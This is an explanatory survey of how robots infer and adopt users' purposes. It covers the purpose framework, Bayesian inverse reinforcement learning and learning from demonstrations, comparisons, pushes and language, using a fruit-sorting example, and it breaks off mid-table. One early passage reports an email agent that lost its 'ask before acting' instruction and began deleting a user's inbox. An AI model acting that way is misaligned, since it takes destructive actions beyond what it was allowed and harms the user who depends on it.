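# How robots infer a user's purposes through interaction and make them their own objectives

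## What it means for a robot to take on a user's purpose

A robot takes on a user's purpose when it forms an internal representation of what that person wants and uses it to guide its learning and actions. An industrial arm on a fixed production line does not need this, because an engineer knows the job beforehand and programs it. Designers of robots for homes, shops and farms do not know the places where the robots will work or the people who will use them, and two owners of the same machine may want opposite things from it. Work on this problem comes partly from developmental robotics, which studies robots that build up skills through their own activity, and partly from AI alignment, which tries to make the objectives of AI systems match human intentions.

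The recurring example below is a robot in a kitchen with some fruit and two bowls. Its user wants it to sort the fruit, but the robot does not know whether the user means by colour or by type.

### Robots that set their own goals

In conventional robot design, the engineer chooses the domain (the robot's body and surroundings) and the task in advance. *Motivation as a tool for designing lifelong learning robots* (Romero, Bellas and colleagues, 2020) describes how learning methods took over part of the engineer's work as tasks grew harder. The engineer still chooses the domain and the task, but the robot works out its own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions from what it observes. In reinforcement learning, the engineer expresses the task as a reward function, a rule that scores states or actions, and the robot learns by trial and error to collect a high score. For a robot sorting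 fruit, the rule might give one point for each piece in the correct bowl, so somebody has to know which bowl is correct.

In open-ended learning, the robot has no assigned task and sets its own goals. It gathers skills as it pursues them, usually guided by intrinsic motivations, which are internal rewards for novelty, surprise or growing competence. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and Colas (2023) found no consensus on what separates open-ended learning from continual or lifelong learning. They proposed a single elementary property, which is that the process keeps producing, from time to time and without end, elements such as observations or goals that an observer considers novel. They focus mainly on goal-conditioned agents, whose policy takes a goal as input alongside the current observation, so that one controller can accumulate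 many skills.

Ideally, a robot would be prepared for requests nobody has made yet. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) expresses this ideal as an objective function: find the controller settings that, after a period of free exploration, give the highest expected reward on goals drawn from all those possible in the environment. But a kitchen offers an enormous number of things to do with an apple, most of them useless to its owner. Practice time is short, so a robot that tries to learn them all will learn only a little about each.

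Cartoni and colleagues tested this in simulation, with a robot arm, three coloured cubes and two boxes. When a user's purpose directed the arm to practise with either blue or green objects, it learned to pick up cubes of that colour and place them in a box. Two open-ended learners without a purpose did not begin to learn that skill. The directed robots did somewhat worse with objects outside their purpose, as expected when practice time is limited. Most of the averages come from three training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

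A robot that explores freely may waste practice, but a more serious problem is that it may do things its user would forbid, such as pushing a wine glass off the table to see what happens. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that this kind of risk is built into open-endedness. An observer who knows a system's fixed reward function can predict that it will favour high-scoring behaviour, but an open-ended system has no fixed reward function to base predictions on. By the definition they adopt, an observer who stops learning about such a system will always encounter later behaviour that is harder to predict. Passing a safety check today is therefore weak evidence about what the system will do next month.

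This position paper is mainly about software agents built on large language models, but one of its cases applies fairly well to robots. An email agent was told to ask before acting, lost that instruction when the system compressed its working memory, and began deleting the user's inbox. A user's wish is useful only if the machine keeps it in a form that continues to govern its behaviour.

### Purposes, goals, needs and missions

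Where should a designer put a purpose, if not in a description of the task? Romero and colleagues answered: in the robot itself. They define a motivational space, made of variables that the robot can measure in any surroundings, such as its battery level. A need is a point or region in that space which the robot seeks to reach or maintain. Each need has a drive, a number that expresses how far the robot currently is from satisfying it:

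$$D_j = f_j(x_t - n_j)$$

Here $x_t$ is the robot's current position in the motivational space, $n_j$ is the position at which need $j$ is met, and $f_j$ is a function the designer picks. A steeper $f_j$ makes the need urgent sooner. A goal is any state of the surroundings that lowers a drive when the robot reaches it. The need for charge might lead the robot to a wall socket in one house and a docking station in another, and the robot has to discover which.

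This solves the designer's problem and leaves the user out. All the purposes in the scheme are ones the designer put there before delivery, and no designer knows how a particular household likes its fruit. The purpose framework, a later development of the same line of work, adds the user. It has three levels:

- Human purposes are what a designer or user wants the robot to do, learn or avoid, stated independently of any particular setting.
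- Robot purposes are the robot's internal representations of purposes, and they too are independent of the setting. The first version of the framework called them "desires".
- Goals are concrete states that fulfil a purpose in one particular setting.

A purpose, such as having fruit sorted by colour, can apply in many kitchens. A goal is a specific arrangement that achieves the purpose in one kitchen, such as both red apples in the left bowl and the banana in the right, and it can't be applied in a house with no bananas. A user normally has the purpose in mind, while the robot sees only the goals for particular kitchens.

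Robot purposes can be grouped by where they come from. Needs come from the designer. Some needs are implicit, like a reflex in the control code that stops the arm short of an obstacle without representing any objective. Others are explicit, with a measurable variable and a value attached to it, like battery charge. Curiosity can be a need, and so can a safety rule, which designers would often rank above anything a user asks for. Missions are purposes that the robot learns after deployment, usually from a user's instructions or demonstrations. A robot can also generate a mission as a means to an existing purpose, such as learning to open doors so it can reach the kitchen.

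| Term | Where it comes from | Tied to one setting? | In the fruit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human purpose | The user or designer | No | Fruit sorted by colour |
| Need | The designer builds it in | No | Keep the battery charged |
| Mission | The robot learns it, usually from a user | No | The robot's own representation of "one colour per bowl" |
| Goal | A purpose applied to a setting | Yes | Red apples left, banana right |

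A robot could be able to represent its user's purposes and still never acquire one, because nothing leads it to find out what they are. The framework therefore allows for needs that act as "meta-purposes", which lead the robot to interact with users to acquire missions and to learn how much each outcome is worth and which mission comes first. *From Language to Drives* (Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, 2026) builds one explicitly, an "alignment need" whose drive prompts the robot to seek clarification until it has a coherent representation of what the user intends. The user can give such a robot missions only because its designer has already given it a motive to acquire them.

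The framework takes its vocabulary from psychology, with one deliberate change. All of a robot's purposes ultimately come from designers and users, whereas a person's purposes are normally their own.

The European research project PILLAR-Robots centred on the concept. Its dates are October 2022 to September 2026, according to the *autonomous robotics* page of ISTC-CNR, an Italian cognitive science institute that took part. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists a coordinator in A Coruña, Spain, and the aim of bringing purposeful open-ended robots to technology readiness level 5, roughly a technology that works in realistic conditions but is not yet a product. The fields of application are agri-food, "edutainment", and industrial or retail spaces without a fixed layout. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers work up to March 2025, describes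 research on inferring purposes and balancing motivations, with demonstrators being prepared for all three fields. Real-world testing had started by then, including tests of purpose-driven behaviour and of interaction with users. The report gives no performance figures.

### The formal core

People say that a robot "understands" what its user wants. The framework's mathematics replaces that with a statement about which things have to match.

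The domain $d$ has a set of states, $S_d$. A state fully describes the situation, including which fruit lies in which bowl, where the arm is, and how much charge remains. Neither the user $h$ nor the robot $c$ has direct access to the state. The user receives observations from a set $O_h$ and the robot from a different set $O_c$, because an eye and a camera capture different information from the same scene.

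Most of what the user observes is irrelevant to any one purpose. An encoding space $E_{h,i}$ keeps only what bears on purpose number $i$, and an encoding function turns observations into points of that space:

$$f_{h,i}^{O-E}: O_h \to E_{h,i}$$

For a user who cares about colour, each point could be a list of the colours in each bowl. The list leaves out the shape of the fruit and the position of the bowls, which makes the purpose independent of the kitchen.

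Next comes a utility function, $f_{h,i}^{E-U}$, which assigns a number to every point in the encoding space. The purpose is the set of points where that number is not zero:

$$P_{h,i} = \{\, e \in E_{h,i} \;:\; f_{h,i}^{E-U}(e) \neq 0 \,\}$$

Positive utility marks outcomes the user wants, negative utility marks outcomes the user wants to avoid, and zero marks outcomes that don't matter for that purpose. Our user might assign +1 to every encoding in which each bowl holds a single colour and no colour appears in both bowls. A separate purpose could assign −1 to every encoding in which there is fruit on the floor.

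A purpose produces a goal when somebody applies it to a domain. The user's goal is the set of observations whose encodings fall inside the purpose:

$$G_{h,i,d} = \{\, o_h \in O_h \;:\; f_{h,i}^{O-E}(o_h) \in P_{h,i} \,\}$$

Behind those observations lie the actual states that give rise to them, and the framework's term for that set is the state-goal.

The robot has the same apparatus: its own observations, its own encoding space $E_{c,i}$, its own utility function. For a need, the designer writes the utility function by hand. For a mission, the numbers have to come from the user, and the connection is the alignment function, written $f_{h,c,i}^{E-E}$. It takes a point in the robot's encoding space, $E_{c,i}$, and returns the point in the user's space, $E_{h,i}$, to which it corresponds. The mission consists of all robot encodings whose human counterparts belong to the user's purpose,

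$$M_{c,i} = \{\, m \in E_{c,i} \;:\; f_{h,c,i}^{E-E}(m) \in P_{h,i} \,\}$$

and each of them inherits the utility of its counterpart:

$$f_{c,i}^{E-U}(m) = f_{h,i}^{E-U}\big(f_{h,c,i}^{E-E}(m)\big)$$

The function has to map from robot to human because the robot starts from what it has encoded and needs to determine how much the user values it.

The framework defines success as triangular alignment, which holds for a given purpose and domain when the user's goal and the robot's goal pick out the same states. The triangle's corners are the user's goal, the robot's goal, and the states of the world. Alignment depends on states because the user's and the robot's internal representations may have nothing in common. For example, a string of numbers in a robot's memory need not resemble a person's idea of red, as long as it sorts situations in the same way.

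The definition needs both the set of states and the inherited utilities, because a purpose includes outcomes to avoid as well as outcomes to bring about. A robot with the right states but the signs of their utilities reversed would throw fruit on the floor. The definition of a state-goal treats each state as if it produced one definite observation, but observations in the framework are probabilistic. The same state can produce different readings. This hardly matters for fruit in good light, but in a dim room or with a partly hidden bowl, a designer would have to specify how likely a state must be to produce the right observation before it counts.

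The larger gap is the alignment function. By this definition, a mission is built from the correct correspondence between robot and human encodings, but a real robot has only an estimate of that correspondence. In these terms, methods for interpreting behaviour, asking questions and discovering relevant features are all ways of improving the estimate.

### Right in one kitchen, wrong in the next

Suppose the user wants the fruit sorted by colour, but the robot has formed the mission of sorting it by type. Each piece goes into one of two bowls, so three pieces allow eight arrangements.

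| Kitchen | Fruit | Arrangements sorted by colour | Arrangements sorted by type | Arrangements that satisfy both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana kitchen | Two red apples, one yellow banana | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pear kitchen | One red apple, one green apple, one green pear | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the banana kitchen, the robot puts the apples together and the banana by itself. This is exactly what the user wants, and triangular alignment holds fully, even though the robot has the wrong purpose. Watching the robot work there would never reveal the mistake. But the user may move house or buy different fruit. In the pear kitchen, the robot puts the two apples together when the user wanted the two green fruits together, and no arrangement would satisfy both purposes.

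This could have two causes. The robot might encode both colour and type but have attached the utility to the wrong one, in which case a single correction could fix it. Or its encoding space might record only type, in which case correction cannot help. In the pear kitchen, for example, either the red apple or the green apple could be alone in a bowl. A robot that encodes only type represents both arrangements as an apple on one side and an apple with a pear on the other, but the user values only one of them. No alignment function defined on those encodings can assign the two arrangements different values, so the robot has to acquire a new feature before it can acquire the mission.

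Although a purpose is meant to be independent of any domain, a robot's alignment with it has to hold in each domain. A robot's success in one home is good evidence about how it will do in the next only if the first home contained situations where the different purposes it might have inferred would have led to different results.

Once a robot has the correct mission, it must still turn it into goals for the room it is in, acquire the skill to reach them, and settle conflicts with its other purposes, such as when its battery runs low halfway through the job. How much skill it needs depends on what the user wants, and the framework separates two cases. If the user only wants tidy bowls tonight, the robot needs to find at least one state that fulfils the purpose and be able to reach it reliably. If the user plans to ask for particular arrangements later (apples on the left one day, on the right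 the next), the robot must be able to reach every state that fulfils the purpose, or as many as possible. This second case is open-ended learning within limits set by the user, and the framework scores it by the robot's average competence over all those states.

### How a purpose can get from the user to the robot

The framework lists three main routes. It is conceptual, with definitions, proofs of conditions under which alignment holds, and hypothetical scenarios. It can explain what each route requires, but it reports no experiments and so offers no evidence about which works best.

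The simplest way to give a robot a purpose is to hardwire it. The designer fixes the encoding space, the utilities and the priorities before delivery, which produces needs. This suits purposes that nearly every user shares, such as not injuring anyone. However, it is hard to write a purpose by hand that matches what people actually want, and hardwiring doesn't work for tasks like sorting fruit, where one household sorts by colour and its neighbour by type.

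A user can also convey a purpose through a shared medium, chiefly language. If the robot's encoding space is close enough to the user's, the purpose transfers more or less directly. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues take this approach with large language models. But the same words can mean different things to the speaker and the listener. For example, "Sort the fruit" doesn't specify what to sort by. "Sort the fruit by colour" does, but it still leaves questions such as where a yellowish-green pear belongs. The robot may need a good deal of feedback before it interprets a sentence as the speaker meant it.

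The remaining route is for the robot to generalise from examples of goals to the purpose behind them. The user either shows the robot several finished arrangements or approves some of the arrangements it produces. This takes the user time, and any finite set of examples fits more than one purpose. How informative an example is depends heavily on where it comes from. A hundred approved arrangements in the banana kitchen would support colour and type equally, while one in the pear kitchen would show which of the two the user meant.

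## Inferring a purpose from what the user does and says

To infer its user's purpose, a robot needs a rule for how much each thing the user does or says should change its belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the user's possible purposes. The robot usually predicts what a user with each purpose would do or say, then raises the probability of the purposes whose predictions best match what the user did or said.

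### From behaviour back to a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function that would explain it. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt Stuart Russell's definition of the problem. The learner has measurements of a person's behaviour in various circumstances, measurements of what that person could sense, and a model of the environment. From these it must determine the reward function the person is optimising.

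Inferring a person's purpose lets a robot act in new scenes, whereas copied movements suit only the scene they came from. A robot that has learned only a motion for carrying red apples to the left has no action for a lemon. If it has learned that matching colours earn reward, it can work out a new policy for whatever fruit it encounters.

Behaviour is never enough to identify a single reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal. That set always has many members, including the function that gives zero to everything, under which any behaviour is optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which are measurable properties of a situation.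 They had in mind tasks like driving, where people find it hard to write down how they trade one consideration off against another. For the fruit robot, one feature could be the share of pieces that lie with others of the same colour, and another the share that lie with others of the same type. The weights $\theta$ then express how much the user cares about each feature.

Ramachandran and Amir assign a probability to each candidate reward function. In a small decision problem they use as an example, the expert's usual action leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain why the expert usually takes that action, so an algorithm that returns a single reward function must choose among these explanations arbitrarily.

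Goal inference applies the same reasoning to a set of candidate goals instead of a space of reward functions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as an account of how people infer one another's goals. In their account, an observer assumes that others plan towards their goals and reasons back from their actions to the goal.

### How much one choice should count

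People slip. If a robot assumed that its user always chose the best option, one misplaced apple would rule out the true purpose for good. The noisy-rational model assumes instead that people choose better options more often, but not always:

$$P(c \mid p) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, V_p(c)\big)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, V_p(c')\big)}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options open to the user, $c$ is the one they chose, and $V_p(c)$ is its value to a user with purpose $p$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero, every option is equally likely, so the choice gives no evidence about the user's purpose. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit a choice rules out every purpose for which another option would have been better. Only the product of $\beta$ and the values matters, so doubling all the values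 has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the exponential form of the noisy-rational model from the modest assumption that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available. Many probability distributions meet that condition. The noisy-rational model is the one with the greatest entropy, so it makes the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin gives a lower $\beta$. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used the maximum-entropy principle to learn from demonstrations.

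Bayes' rule turns the prediction into an inference:

$$P(p \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid p)\,P(p)}{\sum_{p'} P(c \mid p')\,P(p')}$$

Let the fruit robot begin with probability 0.5 on "by colour" and 0.5 on "by type". Set $\beta$ to 2, and let a placement be worth 1 if it fits the purpose and 0 if it doesn't. A red apple lies in the left bowl and a green pear in the right, and the user is holding a green apple. The right bowl fits only "by colour" and the left bowl fits only "by type". The user chooses the right bowl. Somebody sorting by colour would do this with probability

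$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.88$$

and somebody sorting by type would do it, as a slip, with probability 0.12. Since the two purposes started level, the belief in "by colour" rises to 0.88.

| The user's placement | Fits "by colour" | Fits "by type" | Belief in "by colour" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.50 |
| Green apple beside the green pear, not the red apple | Yes | No | 0.88 |
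| Red apple beside a red apple, not the banana | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |
| Red pear beside the red apple, not the green pear | Yes | No | 0.98 |

The middle placement doesn't change the probabilities because it is equally likely under both purposes. The last placement raises the probability of "by colour" less than the first did, but both multiply the odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4, because they fit only that purpose. The odds go from 1 to 7.4 and then to 55.

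If the user now mistakenly put a green apple with the red one, the odds would drop back to 7.4 and the belief to 0.88. With $\beta$ at 5, the first placement alone would have raised the belief to 0.993, and a mistake in its place would have lowered it to 0.007. A robot that overestimates its user's precision therefore draws confident conclusions from accidental actions.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a robot acting on its belief minimises expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.88 to "by colour" and 0.12 to "by type", a placement that fits only "by colour" has an average reward of 0.88 and one that fits only "by type" has 0.12. The robot therefore sorts by colour, with roughly a one in eight chance of being wrong. The proof treats the belief as fixed, so it doesn't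 account for the value of actions that would improve the belief.

When the possible purposes form a list, a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly, even if the list has thousands of entries. Ramachandran and Amir instead allowed the reward in each state to be any number within a range. The candidate reward functions then fill a continuous space with as many dimensions as there are states, and the average over that space is hard to calculate exactly. They therefore drew samples from the belief, using an algorithm that steps from one candidate to a neighbouring one and is more likely to take steps that lead to greater probability. They tested it on random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and on simulated experts who acted well but imperfectly. It recovered reward functions closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less reward.

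### Treating every signal as a choice

In the placement example, the user's options are plainly the two bowls. It is less obvious what a user was choosing between when they shoved the robot's arm or said "not there". In Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational choice, the robot treats whatever the user does as a noisy-rational choice from some set of options. The designer has to supply the option set and a grounding function, which converts each option into robot behaviour. Shoves and sentences need this conversion because a reward function can only score trajectories (the robot's paths through successive states).

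When a user switches a robot off, the robot can treat this as a choice between two trajectories. Pressing the switch corresponds to the trajectory so far followed by standing still, while doing nothing corresponds to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. By pressing it, the user has in effect preferred the first, so the robot can lower its estimate of how much the user values what it was about to do, and avoid doing it next time as well. Even the state of a room the robot hasn't touched can count as a choice, since shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence that somebody wanted them there.

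A robot draws wrong inferences from sensible behaviour if its designer is wrong about what else the user might have done. The options are known when the robot shows the user two things to choose from, but for most signals the designer has to guess them.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

When a user demonstrates a task, the option set is every trajectory they could have shown, and each trajectory stands for itself:

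$$P(\xi_D \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_D)\big)}{\sum_{\xi} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi)\big)}$$

Here $\xi_D$ is the demonstrated trajectory and $r$ is a candidate reward function. The sum in the denominator runs over everything the user could have done, which lets the robot distinguish between purposes that the demonstration satisfies equally well. In the pear kitchen, which has eight possible arrangements, suppose the robot is deciding between "by colour", which two arrangements satisfy, and "anywhere, as long as it's in a bowl", which all eight satisfy. The user demonstrates an arrangement sorted by colour. It is worth 1 under both purposes, so the numerator is the same for each. But somebody sorting by colour would produce that arrangement with probability 0.36, and somebody with no preference would produce it with probability 0.125. The robot's belief in "by colour" rises from 0.5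 to 0.74, because a user who didn't care about colour would have sorted by it only by chance.

A robot arm has infinitely many possible trajectories, so nobody can compute the sum directly. Practical methods estimate it from samples or approximate it near the demonstration. The model also assumes that the user performs the task for its result. A user who exaggerates a movement to teach the robot breaks that assumption.

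In a pairwise comparison, the robot presents two trajectories or two finished arrangements, $A$ and $B$, and the user picks one. With only two options, the noisy-rational model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since the 1950s:

$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(A)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\, r(A)\big) + \exp\big(\beta\, r(B)\big)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,[\,r(A) - r(B)\,]\big)}$$

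Only the difference in reward between the two arrangements affects the user's answer. If the robot shows one arrangement sorted by colour and one sorted by type, the answer moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.88, just as the placement did. If both are sorted by colour, neither purpose predicts a preference, so the answer leaves the belief at 0.5.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a simulated robot that has to cross a room with a rug. The robot doesn't know how much weight to give to walking on the rug, getting it dirty and reaching the far side. If a person compares two routes and prefers the one around the rug to the one over it, the robot can eliminate all the reward functions in which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the destination, because both routes end there. A demonstration of the route around the rug eliminates more reward functions, because the demonstrator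 could have stopped short of the destination or clipped the edge of the rug but did neither.

### Pushing the robot's arm

Robots that work close to people commonly use impedance control. When someone pushes the arm, it gives way like a spring, and when they let go, it returns to its planned path. If the plan is wrong, the person has to keep pushing until the task is over. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) treat the push as evidence about the objective and have the robot change its plan for the rest of the task.

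The option set is all the pushes the user could have applied at that moment. To ground a push, the robot bends its whole planned trajectory $\xi_R$ into the one the user seems to have intended:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

$U_H$ is the force of the push, $\mu$ sets how large the bend is, and the matrix $A$ spreads it smoothly along the path, so that the arm doesn't jerk sideways at one instant and back at the next. The robot then adds up each feature along both trajectories, which gives the totals $\Phi(\xi_H)$ and $\Phi(\xi_R)$. By an approximation to the noisy-rational model, the probability of the intended trajectory is

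$$P(\xi_H \mid \xi_R, \theta) \approx \exp\Big(\theta \cdot \big[\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big] - \lambda \lVert \xi_H - \xi_R \rVert^2\Big)$$

where the last term reflects the effort of pushing. That term doesn't contain the weights $\theta$, so it drops out when the robot looks for the most probable ones. With a bell-shaped prior centred on the robot's initial weights, the most probable weights after each push are

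$$\hat\theta^{\,t+1} = \hat\theta^{\,t} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H^t) - \Phi(\xi_R^t)\big)$$

The robot raises the weight of every feature the push increased and lowers the weight of every feature it reduced. Suppose the fruit robot is carrying a ripe pear too high, and its user presses the arm down. If closeness to the table totals 0.2 along the plan and 0.5 along the bent path, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.5, that feature's weight rises by 0.15. The robot replans with the new weight and carries the remaining fruit lower too. To do this fast enough mid-movement, it keeps only its best estimate of the weights instead of the full belief, so it has no record of how unsure it is.

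Bajcsy and colleagues compared this with impedance control in a study of ten people and a seven-joint arm that carried a cup. Without correction, the arm tilted the cup, carried it too high or passed it over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with each controller. With the learning robot, they used significantly less force, spent less time pushing and got paths closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the impedance controller, but they found it no more predictable. The test was easy because the researchers chose the objective and showed it to participants beforehand, and the robot had to learn only one weight per task, on a feature it had already been given.

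With more features, pushes become ambiguous. Someone who presses the arm down may also pull it a little towards themselves, and the update above treats both changes as deliberate. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) restricts the update to the feature that changed most. The test used a simulated user who wanted a cup nearer the table but tended to drag it towards their own body. Over 100 simulations, this user had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps on average when it learned from every feature, and 3.56 when it learned from one at a time. For a simulated user who never pulled off course, the two rules gave identical results. The restriction would presumably slow the robot down when a user does mean to change two things with one push.

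Losey and colleagues also checked how much the approximations reduced the robot's performance. In a problem small enough to keep a full belief, a robot that kept one lost 0.55 units of reward on a normalised scale, and a robot using the faster approximations lost 0.62. Both did far better than a robot that learned nothing.

The update treats each push as separate evidence, but pushes are often related. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that a person's successive corrections in an intricate task are connected, and that a robot misses information if it learns from them one at a time. For example, a person may first push the robot's arm away from themselves only to get a better grip for the correction they intend to make.

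### When people step in

Before correcting a robot, a person decides to intervene, and until recently most methods discarded what led up to that decision. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) asked whether the timing of an intervention is informative in itself. They used 876 corrections that 120 people made while supervising a seven-joint arm as it picked up objects and put them down.

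The researchers converted each correction into two kinds of pairwise comparison. The first kind captures how people correct. The researchers aligned the corrected path with the path the robot would otherwise have taken, and counted the corrected one as better at each of 30 points. The second kind captures when people correct. The researchers assumed that the user's opinion of the robot's behaviour steadily worsens until the user steps in, so each moment before the intervention counts as better than the next. They also tried a version in which opinion rises to a peak and then falls. Small neural networks learned a value function from these pairs, which scores how good the robot's behaviour is at any moment with respect to a possible goal.

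A person's true value function can't be observed directly, so Wang and Fitzgerald tested the inferred one in two indirect ways. They used it to locate the position the user wanted and measured the divergence from the right answer, where zero is perfect. They also used it to predict how soon the person would intervene.

| What the value function learned from | Divergence from the true goal | Forecasting error |
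|---|---|---|
| How people corrected, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| When people stepped in, steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| When people stepped in, peak then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

These figures come from the runs used to select the models. In the final comparison, a model that used both kinds of evidence located goals best, but not significantly better than models that used either kind alone, and it forecast no better than steady decline alone. In this data, then, timing is most useful for anticipating the next complaint. It helps most clearly with working out what the user wants when the robot hasn't yet seen the correction. The models did nearly as well on people whose corrections were not in the training data, which suggests that people grow dissatisfied in similar ways. The models have not yet been used to control a robot, and they were trained using the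 true goals, which a robot in a home would not have.

### Moving the objects instead of the robot

Users can't express some wishes by moving a robot's arm. Dragging the arm away from a laptop also takes it further from the table edge and from the cup beside the laptop, and lengthens its path, so the robot can't tell which change the user wanted. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, let the user edit a virtual scene instead. The robot replays the same motion, and the user moves or alters objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the motion itself doesn't change, the change in the objects has to be what made it acceptable.

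The FERRET system learns from traces, which are sequences of states running from bad to good. In a robot trace the arm moves away from the laptop, and in an environment trace the laptop moves away from the arm. A neural network learns to give each state a cost that falls along the trace, using a loss based on the Bradley-Terry formula. One version of the network receives the position of the gripper relative to each object and properties such as whether a cup is open. Two others receive a graph of the whole scene and must learn which relations matter.

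In the most informative of the three tests, a harmless cup sat next to the laptop. From robot traces, no version could learn that the robot had to avoid only the laptop, and all assigned a high cost to the whole area around both objects. From environment traces, in which the laptop moved and the cup stayed, the version with the gripper-to-object positions learned a cost close to the true one. An earlier method that uses only object positions still failed, and the graph versions marked too wide an area. In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The graph versions did best, with almost no false alarms for a closed cup.

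These results come from simulation, using traces that the researchers made themselves, with five training runs for each number of traces. Ngui and colleagues have yet to run a user study, so nobody knows whether ordinary people would find editing a scene natural. Edits can also be ambiguous. Moving a laptop away from the arm may also move it away from the cup, and the robot has to work out which distance mattered. But the method suits the fruit robot well. If a user leaves the motion alone and swaps the green apple for a red one of the same size, colour is almost the only possible explanation for the edit.

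### Putting it in words

When the user gives an instruction, the option set is all the instructions they might have given. Jeon and colleagues ground each instruction in the set of trajectories consistent with it and treat those trajectories as equally likely, so the instruction's value is their average reward. Learning which trajectories are consistent with which words is itself a hard problem for the robot.

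Treating an instruction as a choice allows the robot to learn from what the user didn't say. A robot that stood still would comply with "Do not go into the water", but a user who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The fruit robot can apply the same reasoning. Suppose the user in the pear kitchen might say "Put the fruit in the bowls", "Sort it by colour" or "Sort it by type", and might want the fruit sorted by colour, sorted by type or only cleared off the worktop, each with probability one third. If the user wants it sorted by colour, the vague "Put the fruit in the bowls" gets them that result a quarter of the time, since two of the eight arrangements satisfy them, while "Sort it by colour" always does. With $\beta$ at 2, they would use the vague sentence only 16% of the time. A user who only wants a clear worktop would use it a third of the time. On hearing it, the robot therefore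 raises its belief in "clear worktop" from 0.33 to 0.50.

The same calculation gives too little weight to a specific request. When the user says "Sort it by colour", the belief in "by colour" reaches only 0.63. Most of the remaining probability goes to "clear worktop", because a user who is happy with any arrangement loses nothing by asking for a particular one. Real people seldom bother to specify things they don't care about, but the model doesn't account for this unless the designer adds a penalty for saying more than necessary.

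### When the possible goals can't be listed

The methods described so far assume that the robot has a list of possible purposes, or at least of features, to form beliefs about. But a person cooking dinner could be making any of countless dishes. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called BALI for such cases. The user mentions a loose preference, such as wanting something sweet and healthy, then starts cooking, taking turns with the robot.

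At each turn, a large language model summarises what the user has said and done, proposes dishes that would fit, and scores how well each one fits. Dishes drop off the list when new actions make them implausible, and others are added. The robot then looks a few steps ahead, scores possible actions by how much they would help with the listed dishes and the stated preferences, and carries out the first step of the best sequence. It can also ask a question when it is unsure enough to justify the interruption. The language model's scores replace the noisy-rational likelihood, so the method can consider a dish that nobody entered in advance. But the scores don't come from an explicit model of how people choose, and a dish rated at 60% isn't guaranteed to be right 60% of the time.

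Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions, in which the user was making one of 30 recipes unknown to the robot. The recipes averaged about 23 steps.

| Method | Best guess correct | Correct dish in top three | Unhelpful robot actions per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences only (small language model) | 56% | 87% | 13.1 |
| Actions only | 50% | 87% | 11.8 |
| Dialogue only, with Bayesian updating | 57% | 90% | 13.4 |
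| BALI, no questions | 58% | 98% | 4.9 |
| BALI, with questions (small language model) | 75% | 99% | 4.1 |
| BALI, with questions (large language model) | 79% | 99% | 3.1 |

Combining words and actions barely improved the robot's best guess, but it cut unhelpful actions by more than half, probably because a robot can often help without knowing the exact dish. If all the leading candidates need chopped fruit, for example, it can chop fruit. The robot had to ask questions, about two per session, to separate the last few candidates. With questions, its last wrong guess reportedly came within the first 7% of a session, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where its best guess was wrong at a fifth to a quarter of all steps.

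The simulated users made no mistakes and never changed their minds, which makes any method that learns from actions look better than it is. Three more trials used a real arm, with members of the research group as participants. One participant asked for "something quick" and began preparing a smoothie, but the robot misread them and started blending while there were still ingredients to fetch. Each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute, which is a long wait for someone who is cooking.

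### What each channel conveys, and at what cost

| Channel | Conveys well | Conveys badly or not at all | What it asks of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A whole task, including where it should end | Which of several features that vary together mattered | The ability to do the task, and the time |
| Comparison | A fine distinction between two outcomes | Anything the two outcomes share | A moment per answer, but many answers |
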